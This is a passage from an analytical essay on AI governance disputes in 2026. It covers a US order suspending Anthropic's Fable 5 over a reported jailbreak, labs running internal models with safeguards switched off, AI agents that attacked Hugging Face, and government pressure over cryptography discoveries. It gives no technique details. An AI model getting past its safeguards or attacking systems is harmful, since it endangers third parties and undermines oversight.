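The secrecy was the worse part. A user who knows about a block can complain, rephrase the question or go to a competitor, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may just conclude that his idea was bad. Nobody outside Anthropic could overrule its rule, so the only appeal was to public opinion. That appeal worked quickly, partly because Anthropic had disclosed the policy itself and partly because those affected were well-known researchers with large audiences. A small company with the same complaint would probably have waited much longer.

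### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Three days after the release, the US government responded to the Amazon report with an order barring access by foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

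Anthropic complied and began to negotiate. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said that Congress should set out the process in law and that the process should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

The government lifted the controls 18 days later. By then Anthropic had trained the stricter classifier and promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of these commitments continued existing work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's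 "alignment" with US interests. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to avoid a long fight.

Both sides can cite this episode. A company in Germany that had built its product on Fable lost access to the model overnight, with no notice, hearing or official to write to, while a company running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines was unaffected. Willison thought it reasonable for the open letter's signatories to worry about similar action against open weights. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, being able to withdraw Fable within hours would have been extremely valuable, and nobody could have withdrawn Kimi.

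The episode counts most clearly against letting officials use that ability without explaining why. Anthropic could at least negotiate, since it had something the government wanted, but its customers had to wait for the outcome.

OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, at the government's request. Unlike an order, a request leaves a company nothing to challenge in court, and customers can't tell how free the company was to refuse. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and that Amodei resisted. After the June order, other developers have good reason to treat such requests as more than advice.

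### Unrestricted models inside the companies

The government's order concerned a model behind some of the strongest safeguards on the market. Developers face much less interference with the versions they run themselves. Alan Chan, of the research group GovAI, told reporters on September 29 that models inside the laboratories often haven't gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought running models with their cyber safeguards off might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one. He also doubted that the tests companies publish reflect how they use their models.

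Chan and his colleague Sam Manning had just published a paper on AI speeding up its own development, with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. So they aren't hostile outsiders, though they don't have complete access to what happens inside these companies. Their warning fits what OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted about their own tests, but it doesn't establish how often staff use unrestricted models for everyday work, which matters more for the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Switching safeguards off for a while is reasonable for testing, but not because a manager finds them annoying.

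Here the developer decides alone, and people outside usually can't object because they don't know about it. Even Hugging Face learned whose models had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. An outside auditor with access to the logs could fix this if the company had to show who ran which version, for what purpose and with which safeguards off. Publishing the weights wouldn't provide that information. Even an audit would be hard at present. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

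### Restricting discoveries in cryptography

By December 2026, the argument had moved from models to the discoveries made with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Early that month, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research in the field and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

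The companies replied on December 5 in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Szilard faced the same problem, and Bostrom would largely agree with her, since he calls censorship a stopgap at best.

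As with software flaws, a stopgap is most useful if banks and governments can replace the vulnerable systems before anyone else finds the weakness. Secrecy can also slow the replacement if the people who have to pay for it don't believe it is urgent. Pausing the research has a further drawback, because the work that finds a weakness may also be needed to check whether the replacement is any better. Goldwasser's objection is therefore much stronger against the reported request than against what the companies said they were doing.

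The companies and the agency also have different interests. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret and unrepaired. Anthropic and OpenAI want to be on good terms with a government that can take their products off the market. Nearly everyone who uses a phone or a bank depends on the affected systems, and most of them live outside the United States. They can't contest a decision to withhold a flaw they have never heard of. An independent panel of cryptographers from several countries could review the findings in confidence and set a publication date. Such a panel has already reviewed the separate results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic made public in November, but it had no say over what the companies kept back.
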